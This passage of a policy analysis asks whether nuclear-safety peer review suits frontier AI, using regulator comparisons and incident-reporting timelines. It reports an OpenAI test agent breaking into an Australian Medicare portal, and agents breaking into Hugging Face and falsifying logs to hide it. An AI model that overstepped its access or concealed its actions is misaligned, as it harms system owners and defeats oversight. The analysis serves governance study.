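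Wasil's objection is about enforcement, and it applies to the stricter proposals as much as the modest ones. The IAEA can inspect a country but cannot punish it. When its inspectors found that Iran had violated the NPT, the agency had to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Sanctions led to the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew from it two years later. The chemical weapons inspectorate suspended some of Syria's privileges, but Russia's support blocked stricter measures in the Security Council.

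Inspectors therefore give governments much better information, but a powerful state can still refuse to comply. Wasil still values verification highly and thinks an agreement on AI could be worthwhile even if it lasted only a few decades, provided researchers used the time to learn how to control advanced systems.

As alternatives, the critics Afina and Lewis suggest staged product launches like those the US Food and Drug Administration supervises, and an international panel to collect evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They also favor the model of the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly revise its radio regulations. Staged launches are a form of national licensing, which the Convention also requires, so they disagree with a Convention-style treaty less than their title suggests.

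The comparison also has defenders. In a 2023 article for CIRSD, a Belgrade think tank, Backovsky and Bryson observe that several people from the AI field had called for something like the IAEA, while nuclear policy specialists advised against it. They answer some of the specialists' criticisms but accept that the parallel has limits. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because a nuclear method that would clearly fail for AI can also be instructive. Hatz's argument is a sound defence of studying the Convention, though it gives less support for copying it.

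### The facts in dispute

Advocates of peer review assume that governments with frontier developers have, or will soon have, regulators worth reviewing. A country with no AI regulator would have little to report. Peer review also depends on governments answering frankly. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. The study found that sharing help on complex technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. It is uncertain whether the United States and China would trust each other that much over AI.

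The case for inspection depends instead on whether chips and data centres will remain a reliable sign of what a company can build. If they do, inspectors can detect a large undeclared project, and a treaty that relies on governments' own reports forgoes information that inspections could provide. If small or scattered facilities can produce dangerous systems, inspectors will miss those facilities, and so will the regulators whose work a peer review examines.

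The case for company review depends on whether developers would lose enough from a rival's accident to make them share what they know before one happens. All the proposals also depend on reviews being fast enough, because an AI developer may release several generations of models between one review meeting and the next, while a reactor changes little in that time.

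## Whether frontier AI meets the conditions that peer review depends on

The Convention's review relies on conditions that held reasonably well for nuclear power in the 1990s. Most countries with reactors had a regulator or were prepared to create one, and engineers agreed on the basic principles of safety. Reactors changed slowly, civil plants were mostly separate from military ones, and operators benefited when other operators avoided accidents. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions partly and others hardly at all.

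An incident in Australia helps to test these conditions. In June 2026, OpenAI was internally testing an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. While researching public spending on medicine, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but no individual's records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

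### A regulator to review

The Convention calls for a regulator that can license, inspect and stop a plant, and that is separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy. In late 2026, no major government had an AI regulator that fully matched this description.

| Government | Approve a system before release | Examine a system | Stop a developer | Separation from promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
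| EU | No | Yes | Can take a model off the EU market | Weak: the AI Office also promotes AI |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | No | No, they rely on developers' disclosures | No, but can seek fines | Stronger: an emergency agency and a financial regulator receive reports |
| US federal government | No | If the developer agrees | No specific power | Weak: the testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department |
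| China | Yes, for many public services | Yes | Can suspend a public service | Partial: agencies that promote AI helped write the rules |
| UK | No | If the developer agrees | No specific power | Weak: the testing institute belongs to the technology ministry |
| Australia (planned) | Not announced | Yes | Penalties announced | Unclear: the testers belong to the industry department |

The EU has the broadest powers to examine frontier AI. Since August 2026 its AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, take a model off the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But the AI Office belongs to a department that also runs programmes to expand AI in Europe. NISA, Japan's former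 nuclear regulator, was in a similar position inside the ministry that promoted reactors, and foreign delegates would have good reason to ask about the AI Office's independence.

China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Much of the assessment concerns the content a model produces, and the rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

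The United States would be the most important country under review, because most of the leading developers are American. It has no federal licensing law for frontier AI, so its national report would have to rely largely on state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told federal officials to challenge the state laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute has respected technical experts but depends on companies' cooperation. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes MPs' proposal for a regulator that could pause high-risk training, block a release and suspend a service. The committee wanted the regulator to be separate from the Institute so that the same body would not both supply the evidence and enforce the rules.

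The Australian breach shows a gap in most of these arrangements. The agent was an internal system that OpenAI had not released, so the power to approve public services or withdraw products would have had little effect on it. A nuclear licence covers a reactor from construction onwards, and an AI regulator would need similar authority over training and internal testing.

Frontier AI also has too few peers for this kind of review. Under Article 31 of the treaty text published by the IAEA, the Convention could not take effect until 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with at least one reactor that had started up. An AI treaty that required 17 states with frontier developers might never take effect, because only a few countries have them. Regulators from other countries could still ask good questions, but few would have supervised a frontier training run.

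Supporters of peer review can reply that the Convention obliged parties without a proper regulator to create one, and that an AI treaty could do the same and set a deadline. This is a good answer for governments that want help, but less convincing for the United States, which has the money and expertise to create a regulator and has so far chosen not to.

Australia decided to create an AI safety regulator without a treaty. The government announced its plans less than two months after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed OpenAI's Medicare breach, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). As in Japan after Fukushima, a failure at home probably did more to change the government's mind than foreign advice would have.

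### Agreed principles

The drafters of the Convention could leave out detailed standards because governments already agreed on more general ones. In 1993 the IAEA published its safety fundamentals for nuclear installations, and the treaty's duties follow them closely. So a reviewer who asks about defence in depth knows roughly what a satisfactory answer would contain.

Governments agreed on safety principles before they adopted either the Convention on Nuclear Safety or the later convention on radioactive waste. The preamble to the first convention calls for the second, but says that work on it should begin only after governments have reached "broad international agreement" on the fundamentals of waste safety. The IAEA published those fundamentals in 1995, and governments adopted the waste convention in 1997.

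The principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), like other general statements on AI, call for systems to be robust, secure and safe. A government could satisfy that wording with almost any policy. Hatz records disagreement about the risks of AI as one of the main objections to the nuclear comparison. The British committee found that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It listed the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm as a gap in the law.

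Some nuclear principles are also hard to apply to frontier AI, such as Article 18's rule that technology must be proven or tested. A frontier model is valuable largely because it can do things its predecessors could not, so there is little experience with its new abilities, and tests may miss some of them. A strict version of the rule would forbid most new models, while a looser version would let each developer decide how much testing is enough.

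Defence in depth fits AI better. OpenAI's agent lacked some of the safeguards that public models have, it could reach the open internet, and no alarm stopped it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if one uses the internet in a forbidden way. Governments could agree on such measures without settling whether AI might one day threaten humanity.

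The strongest argument for using the Convention as a model is that a treaty could start with containment, monitoring and incident reporting, where views are converging. OpenAI, the British committee and the Australian government all favour some duty to report. These topics would be enough for a useful first review, but they would not cover how dangerous a system may be before a regulator must stop it. No international principle defines that limit, so a peer could not tell a country that it had set the limit too high.

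### Shared interests and rivalry

Nuclear operators rarely compete with operators in other countries. A French plant and an Indian one sell electricity to different customers, so engineers from one lose nothing by helping the other. An accident can still hurt both, and operators in the United States also share liability for accidents. Reactor vendors do compete internationally, and their commercial worries helped defeat the Swiss amendment.

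AI developers are more like the vendors. They sell similar products to the same customers around the world, and a company can quickly lose its position if it delays. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. A company that spent two extra months on safety tests could therefore lose the lead.

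Sharing safety methods may not always reduce the danger either. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. They also found races between closely matched competitors particularly dangerous. In nuclear power, a better emergency pump does not normally lead an operator to build a riskier reactor, although it may help the operator argue for running an old one longer.

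Rivalry between states adds to the problem. American and Chinese officials would each be reviewing the report of a country that their own government regards as its main competitor in AI. The RAND study that Hatz reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of weapons. It also argues that a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

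Smaller countries may have commercial reasons to hold back criticism. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest in the country. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary of the parliamentary inquiry's final report, notes evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can limit even close allies' access to AI. A government that depends on American models might hesitate to embarrass the American regulator. Countries neighbouring a nuclear plant had less to fear from criticising it, since they seldom depended on its owner for an essential technology.

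But developers do share some interests. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of its own records for similar breaches in Australia. It found none, but it evidently thought it might have had the same kind of failure as its rival. Mandatory reporting would also help a company that wants to be open, because its competitors would have to disclose their failures too.

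In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies also called for slower development. Supporters of peer review can take this as a sign that developers recognise a common danger, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But the calls also fit the prisoner's dilemma in the two-reactor example, because a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so first.

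Peer review could help a little with this problem by showing each government whether the others hold their developers to what they promised. Because it does not penalize governments that fail to do so, it can support an agreement to slow down but probably cannot create one.

### The pace of change

In the latest cycle, national reports were due 32 weeks before the review meeting. If the leading AI model changes every seven weeks, it would change four or five times between the report deadline and the meeting, and about 22 times in a three-year cycle.

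| Interval in the Convention's procedure | Length | Changes of lead, at one every seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions due to meeting | 17 weeks | 2 to 3 |
| Reports due to meeting | 32 weeks | 4 to 5 |
| One meeting to the next | 156 weeks | 22 |

These figures are rough because seven weeks is a median, and a few long periods of leadership would lower the totals. A change of leader also may not bring a new kind of risk, since two companies may take turns in the lead with fairly similar systems. Still, delegates would be discussing a report that mentioned none of the most capable models then in use.

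The Australian breach illustrates how that delay could matter. If the latest cycle had run exactly a year later, reports would have been due on 1 September 2026. By then OpenAI had known about the breach for almost three weeks, but the Australian government had not heard of it, so Australia's report could not have mentioned it. Another country could have asked about it in writing by December, so the review would not have missed it entirely, but delegates would have learned of it from the news first.

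The best defence of the slow cycle is that the Convention reviews regulation rather than individual plants. A regulator's legal powers, budget and independence affect its supervision of every model, and they usually change slowly. Delegates could usefully spend a day discussing whether the AI Office is independent enough of its parent department, even if OpenAI had released two new models that month.

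AI regulation is changing fast, though. Between June and November 2026, Australia went from having no dedicated AI regulator to having detailed plans for one, and it expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. Reviews held every three years would reach some countries just before their whole system changed. Reviewers also need to know how a regulator handled recent models, because a power that worked when releases were rare may not work when several models are released in a month.

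The Convention would allow a faster procedure. Article 21 limits the interval between meetings to three years, so the parties could meet annually without an amendment. An AI treaty could provide for short yearly reports a month before each meeting, with written updates after any serious incident. The lead in frontier AI would then change at most about once between report and meeting.

A faster cycle would make participation harder. Some parties to the Convention already file no report, even with three years to prepare one. An annual AI review would probably need fewer members or much shorter reports. It might require full reports only from countries with frontier developers.

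### Civil and military uses

The Convention does not cover reactors on submarines or reactors that make material for weapons, and Article 27 lets a government withhold national security information even about civil plants. The boundary between civil and military is workable because a power station is a particular building with a particular purpose.

AI models have no such boundary between civilian and military use. The same model can help a hospital find a software flaw and help an intelligence agency exploit one. A treaty that excluded every model with a military user might exclude most of the important ones, but a treaty that included them would require governments to answer foreign questions about systems their armed forces rely on.

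Australia already faces this difficulty at home. The government published the 18 recommendations of its rapid review into the breach but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The public therefore cannot check the findings behind the recommendations. Albanese described the breach's direct effects as minor, and other governments would presumably share even less about a serious breach.

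Supporters of a treaty could define its scope by activity instead of by model. It could cover how a company trains, tests and contains a system, and leave out what an army later does with it. Nuclear practice offers some support, since a power plant stays under the Convention even if it supplies electricity to a military base.

That would protect information about military operations, but much of the sensitive information comes from the tests. Other governments would learn which attacks to try from a frank report on whether a model can break into computer networks. The parties could share the method and the regulator's decision but keep the detailed results private. A peer could then ask whether anyone had run a test and what followed, but would have to take the result on trust.

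Secrecy also has drawbacks for the government that imposes it. Hatz reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who argue that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. She also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the American atomic bomb project despite its strict security. If an adversary will learn much of the information anyway, keeping it from friendly regulators may protect less than officials expect.

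### What a duty to notify would have changed in Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another government institute. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files, listed others and created a small test file.

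| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 88 |
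| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notification checking the facts. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told the parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information. A legal deadline would have limited how long OpenAI could wait. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, and the agency had responded as quickly as it actually did, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August, 26 days earlier than it did. As far as OpenAI could tell, the agent had no continuing access, but anyone else could have used the same flaw during those 26 days.

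The same deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, the longest part of the delay, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Services Australia had not noticed either, and that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. A duty that begins at discovery could even reward a company for looking less carefully, so it would need to be paired with a duty to monitor agents and search the records of past runs.

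After OpenAI introduced real-time monitoring, it warned New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The incidents may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that better detection can save more time than a shorter deadline. In October OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of old data for past incidents.

The government caused some of the delay. OpenAI wrote to a public inbox for security tips, and nobody at the agency saw the message for almost 36 hours. The 1986 notification convention has each state name a contact point that is always available, and an equivalent for AI would have been inexpensive. The prime minister's office was unaware of the breach for nine days, which such a contact point might also have prevented. According to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a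 news aggregator's account, the deputy prime minister met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, a week before the company reported the breach.

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, since Services Australia rated its impact as low, yet the government later called it unacceptable. A duty to report whenever an agent enters a system without permission would have covered it.

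Reporting minor breaches is useful because the next one may be more serious. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. If each organisation hears only about its own incidents, no government can see the pattern. An AI version of the Convention's duty to share operating experience would give every party the same warning. In September, an Australian security official instead planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement.

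In early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, the Australian inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside AI companies to report on safety and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report, published in November, contains 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines to reduce delays in reporting incidents and active monitoring to detect risks. The recommendations do not change the law by themselves.

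CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported on 10 November that immediate reporting would become mandatory. The government's position was less definite. Albanese had announced a mandatory scheme, but in November nobody had said how soon companies would have to report. The review's third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asks the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting.

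Australia must also decide whether a company that reports promptly can still face punishment. The rapid review suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. That would give companies a stronger reason to prevent breaches, but also a reason to hide them. The inquiry proposed that regulators should not use the contents of a compulsory report to impose penalties. This resembles the Convention's case for confidentiality, but regulators could still investigate independently and act on the evidence they found.

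The possible offence would not apply to the June breach. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the federal police gave a narrower reason for not investigating: nobody had formally reported a crime.

Because OpenAI does business in Australia, an Australian law could require it to notify the Australian government directly. This gives Australia more leverage than Austria has over a reactor across its border. But a developer with no Australian customers could ignore the law, and its agents could still reach Australian websites. The inquiry suggested that developers training abroad could meet Australia's requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then depend on foreign institutes to examine those companies properly, but several can currently examine only what a company agrees to show them.

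## What existing AI reporting and joint testing show

The institutes that Australia may come to rely on already test AI models together, and some developers publish reports on how they manage risk. The table compares the Convention's review with several such arrangements that governments and companies have set up since 2023.

| Arrangement | Who reports | Who reviews | What the public sees | What follows a bad finding |
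|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention | Governments | Other governments | Most national reports, but not the country reviews | A progress report at the next meeting |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies and other organisations that volunteer | Nobody reviews single reports; the OECD analyses them together | The full reports and the analysis | No set procedure |
| Network of AI institutes | Nobody; the institutes run tests | The institutes, which examine models and test methods | Methods and general results | Better test methods |
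| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Nobody; scientists assess research and governments talk | Reports and summaries | No set procedure |
| Reports on the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | METR and Redwood | The reports | OpenAI decides |
| Embedded evaluators (pledged) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
| White House accord | Six companies | External auditors | Unclear | No legal penalty |
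| US–China dialogue | Both governments, informally | Neither | Short official statements | Unclear |

### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In 2024 it asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025, based on the code's 11 actions. It covers subjects such as risk assessment, information security, governance and incident reporting.

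Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, according to OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and 25 had filed by the time the OECD analysed the reports that September. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu, and advisory firms and research and educational institutions, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Zawya's list, which is incomplete, names neither Meta nor any Chinese developer. The 25 reports therefore cover several of the most important frontier developers and many organisations that are not frontier developers.

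The framework does better than the Convention on publication. The OECD publishes every response in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, whereas a party to the Convention can keep its national report off the IAEA's website. Because organisations answer a common questionnaire, a reader can also compare OpenAI's answer on a subject with Google's. Such comparisons are harder under the Convention because it divides countries into groups for review.

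But the framework has no equivalent of the Convention's written questions. A company's answer to the OECD stands unless a journalist, a researcher or a rival challenges it. The OECD found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, but it based this finding on the organisations' own reports. The parties to the Convention had the same problem when they concluded from their own reports that they were following the Vienna Declaration. The OECD warns that a place on its list is not an endorsement or a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

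The Medicare breach shows how questions from other parties could add to a report. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis, nine days before OpenAI told Australia about the breach. A report filed that day could have described OpenAI's incident procedures accurately and left out the breach. Under a procedure like the Convention's, another party could have asked, after the news came out, for an example of those procedures at work, and OpenAI would have had to answer or visibly decline.

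Getting good evidence on the quality of the reports would require comparing them with events. A researcher could classify each answer as a general policy, a specific practice, or evidence that the practice had worked, and then check the last two against known incidents. The OECD's analysis is a useful first step, but it describes what organisations say they do and does not test whether they do it.

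The best argument for the framework is that writing the report is useful in itself, which supporters of the Convention also argued in 1999. The *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that participating organisations reported several internal benefits. That is plausible, since a company that has to explain who handles incidents may find that it has not assigned anyone, but the evidence, as with the Convention, is the participants' own accounts.

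The OECD launched a second version in June 2026 and invites organisations to update their reports every year. Yearly updates suit AI better than the Convention's three-year cycle, although the leading model would still change several times between reports.

### Governments testing models together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the network's name and refocused its mandate on measuring and evaluating AI. The United Kingdom became its coordinator.

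The network published the results of three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The second tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The testers gave two open models translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, and had both people and a language model grade the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the language model's grades did not always match the human ones.

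That disagreement would complicate any future peer review. Suppose one country reports that a model refused 95 percent of dangerous requests and another reports 85 percent for the same model. Without shared methods, a reviewer cannot tell whether the countries tested different languages, used different graders or found a real weakness.

The third test, of agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so the results are a poor guide to which models are safest. The subject was still a good choice, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal a year later.

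The published lists of participants for the second and third tests name nine members but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Japan's AI Safety Institute counts ten participating countries, so the lists may be incomplete. China does not belong to the network, so a review limited to network members would exclude the main rival of the American developers. The Convention, by contrast, has both Russia and the United States as parties.

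The institutes examine models and methods, but not one another. A British tester does not ask whether Japan's institute has enough staff, can see a model before release, or sits under a ministry that also promotes AI. Delegates to the Convention would ask a nuclear regulator similar questions. The network could supply people qualified to ask them, since its staff have worked together and know how hard the tests are. But its new mandate emphasises measurement, and members would welcome questions about their independence much less than questions about their test methods.

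### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and assess existing research. Their annual report is meant to inform policy without recommending specific policies. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and other groups to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The Assembly limited both to non-military uses of AI.

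Neither body reviews states. A government that takes part in the dialogue does not have to describe how it regulates its developers, and nobody is responsible for examining any description it gives. The panel could still help a later review by establishing what scientists agree on. But the Convention's drafters built on the IAEA's safety fundamentals, which set out what a regulator and an operator should do, and a summary of research does not do that.

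The UN bodies' advantage over the G7 and the network is that every UN member can take part. A country without a frontier developer could raise its concerns there, much as Moldova or Ireland can question a country with reactors. But it could do so only in general discussion, without a report to question.

### Outsiders inside the companies

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). In late August two outside research organisations published reports on the incident: METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood, which studies how to keep control of them. OpenAI also published its own report. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

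These reports were closer to an on-site nuclear review than anything the OECD or the network does, because outsiders studied a specific failure and the public could read their conclusions. They also appeared within about six weeks of the break-in, whereas the Convention's parties first met to discuss Fukushima in detail 17 months after the accident.

The nearest nuclear parallel to METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI is the three IAEA missions that Japan hosted after the 2007 earthquake at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In both cases, experts arrived after something had visibly gone wrong, and what they could see presumably depended on the host's cooperation. Such a review can explain a known failure very well but is less likely to find the next one. The missions to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa did not lead anyone to TEPCO's tsunami estimate for a different plant. METR and Redwood also had no power to order OpenAI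 to change anything.

Embedded evaluators could deal with the timing. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch internal tests, where the Medicare breach began and where most regulators have no authority. They might have asked, before the breach, why an agent under test had access to the open internet.

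Presence alone would not be enough. NISA had inspectors at every Japanese nuclear site before 2011, and they did not make TEPCO build a higher wall. Much depends on terms that a pledge can leave open:

- whether the evaluators can choose what to look at, including failed tests and abandoned models;
- whether they can publish without the company's approval;
- whether they can warn a government directly;
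- who pays them, and whether the company can send them away.

A promise to host evaluators also does not show that they have started work. Outsiders cannot judge either pledge until they know who the evaluators are and have seen a first report. In October, the Australian inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside AI companies. A law requiring this would make the arrangement more durable, because a company could not withdraw when the findings became embarrassing.

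The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but gives outsiders a less direct role. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

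Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that many companies share. No such rules exist for the safety of frontier AI, so an auditor may be able to confirm only that a company follows its own policy, even if that policy is weak. The network's work on test methods could eventually help with this problem. The companies would also have to decide whether to publish the auditors' findings. INPO does not publish its findings on nuclear plants.

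The NRC's power to close a plant also backed INPO's private criticism, whereas the federal government has no specific power to stop an AI developer that fails its audit. Supporters can reply that auditors who serve several companies would learn what good practice looks like and spread it. That would be useful, but it depends on companies letting auditors share lessons with their rivals.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

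The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) put the next round in November, and the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

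It is uncertain whether that round took place. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. Other coverage from that month describes a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, as well as preparations, but does not confirm that the dialogue took place.

Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of these arrangements, this exchange comes closest to the Convention's subject. An American official explaining how the United States tests models before release would have to say that the testing centre depends on developers' consent, and a Chinese official could ask what happens when a developer refuses. The Chinese official would face equally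 awkward questions about systems that companies use internally and never offer to the public.

However, trade and finance officials lead the dialogue, whereas the Convention works partly because its delegates run regulators themselves. Nothing public suggests that either side will submit a written report or that anyone will record whether an answer was satisfactory. The dialogue also has only two members, so an Australian regulator whose systems an American AI agent had entered would not take part.

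Talks like the Shenzhen meeting can leave outsiders little to check. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it includes no specific commitment on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

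The incident channel is more concrete and resembles the 1986 convention on early notification. That convention specifies when a state must give warning, whereas the American and Chinese governments have not published a threshold. Specialists who spoke to VOA disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have qualified under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's.

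Triolo also points out that both governments would first need laws that make their own companies report serious incidents. A government cannot warn another about a breach that its developer has kept to itself, as OpenAI did with Medicare for a month. The channel therefore depends on domestic regulation, which a peer review would examine. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

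### Which parts of peer review exist

Frontier AI now has a common questionnaire with published answers, government testers who compare methods, a scientific panel, an agreed channel for warnings between two rival powers, and at least one outside investigation of a serious failure. Some of these go further than the Convention. For example, the Convention's review does not lead any outside organisation to publish a report on a nuclear company's internal failure.

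None of these arrangements includes the core of the Convention, which for AI would mean that a state reports on how it oversees its developers, answers other states' written questions about the report, and receives an agreed list of challenges. Companies report on themselves, testers examine models, and governments hold discussions. Other governments have no recognised occasion to ask whether the United States could have stopped OpenAI's agent tests, or whether the EU's AI Office is independent enough of the department above it.

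This gap affects the company reviews too. If outside evaluators find a dangerous practice at an AI company and the company disagrees, someone with authority has to decide, which NISA failed to do over Fukushima Daiichi. A peer review of states would examine whether anyone has that authority. If no one does, the evaluators' careful work can end in nothing more than a private recommendation.

### First steps or a substitute

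The hopeful reading has a historical precedent. After Chernobyl, states agreed quickly on the two 1986 conventions, partly because the IAEA's voluntary guidelines already existed. On this view, the OECD's questionnaire and the network's test methods are useful preparation for a political opportunity whose timing nobody can control. They also train the people a review would need.

The OECD would be a natural host because its members already review how well each government enforces the OECD's convention against foreign bribery, through country visits and published reports. The G7 could ask each of its governments to add a short report on how it checks what its companies tell the OECD, and let the other governments ask questions about it. That would need no new organisation and very little new money.

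On the less hopeful reading, these arrangements make a real review less likely. A government under pressure to act can point to a summit, an accord or a questionnaire, just as Japan pointed to a lenient IAEA mission when other parties might have doubted NISA's independence. The accord came from an administration that has told officials to challenge state AI laws, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Companies that choose their own evaluators can argue that a regulator with compulsory powers would only duplicate those evaluators' work.

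These facts don't establish companies' motives, since a company might sign the accord and fill in the questionnaire either to prepare for regulation or to prevent it. How the arrangements change is better evidence. The OECD revised its framework after 16 months, but participation is still voluntary, organisations still supply the reports, and the OECD still tells readers that filing one does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The network replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name. Neither arrangement has become deeper, in the sense that Downs and colleagues used for treaties.

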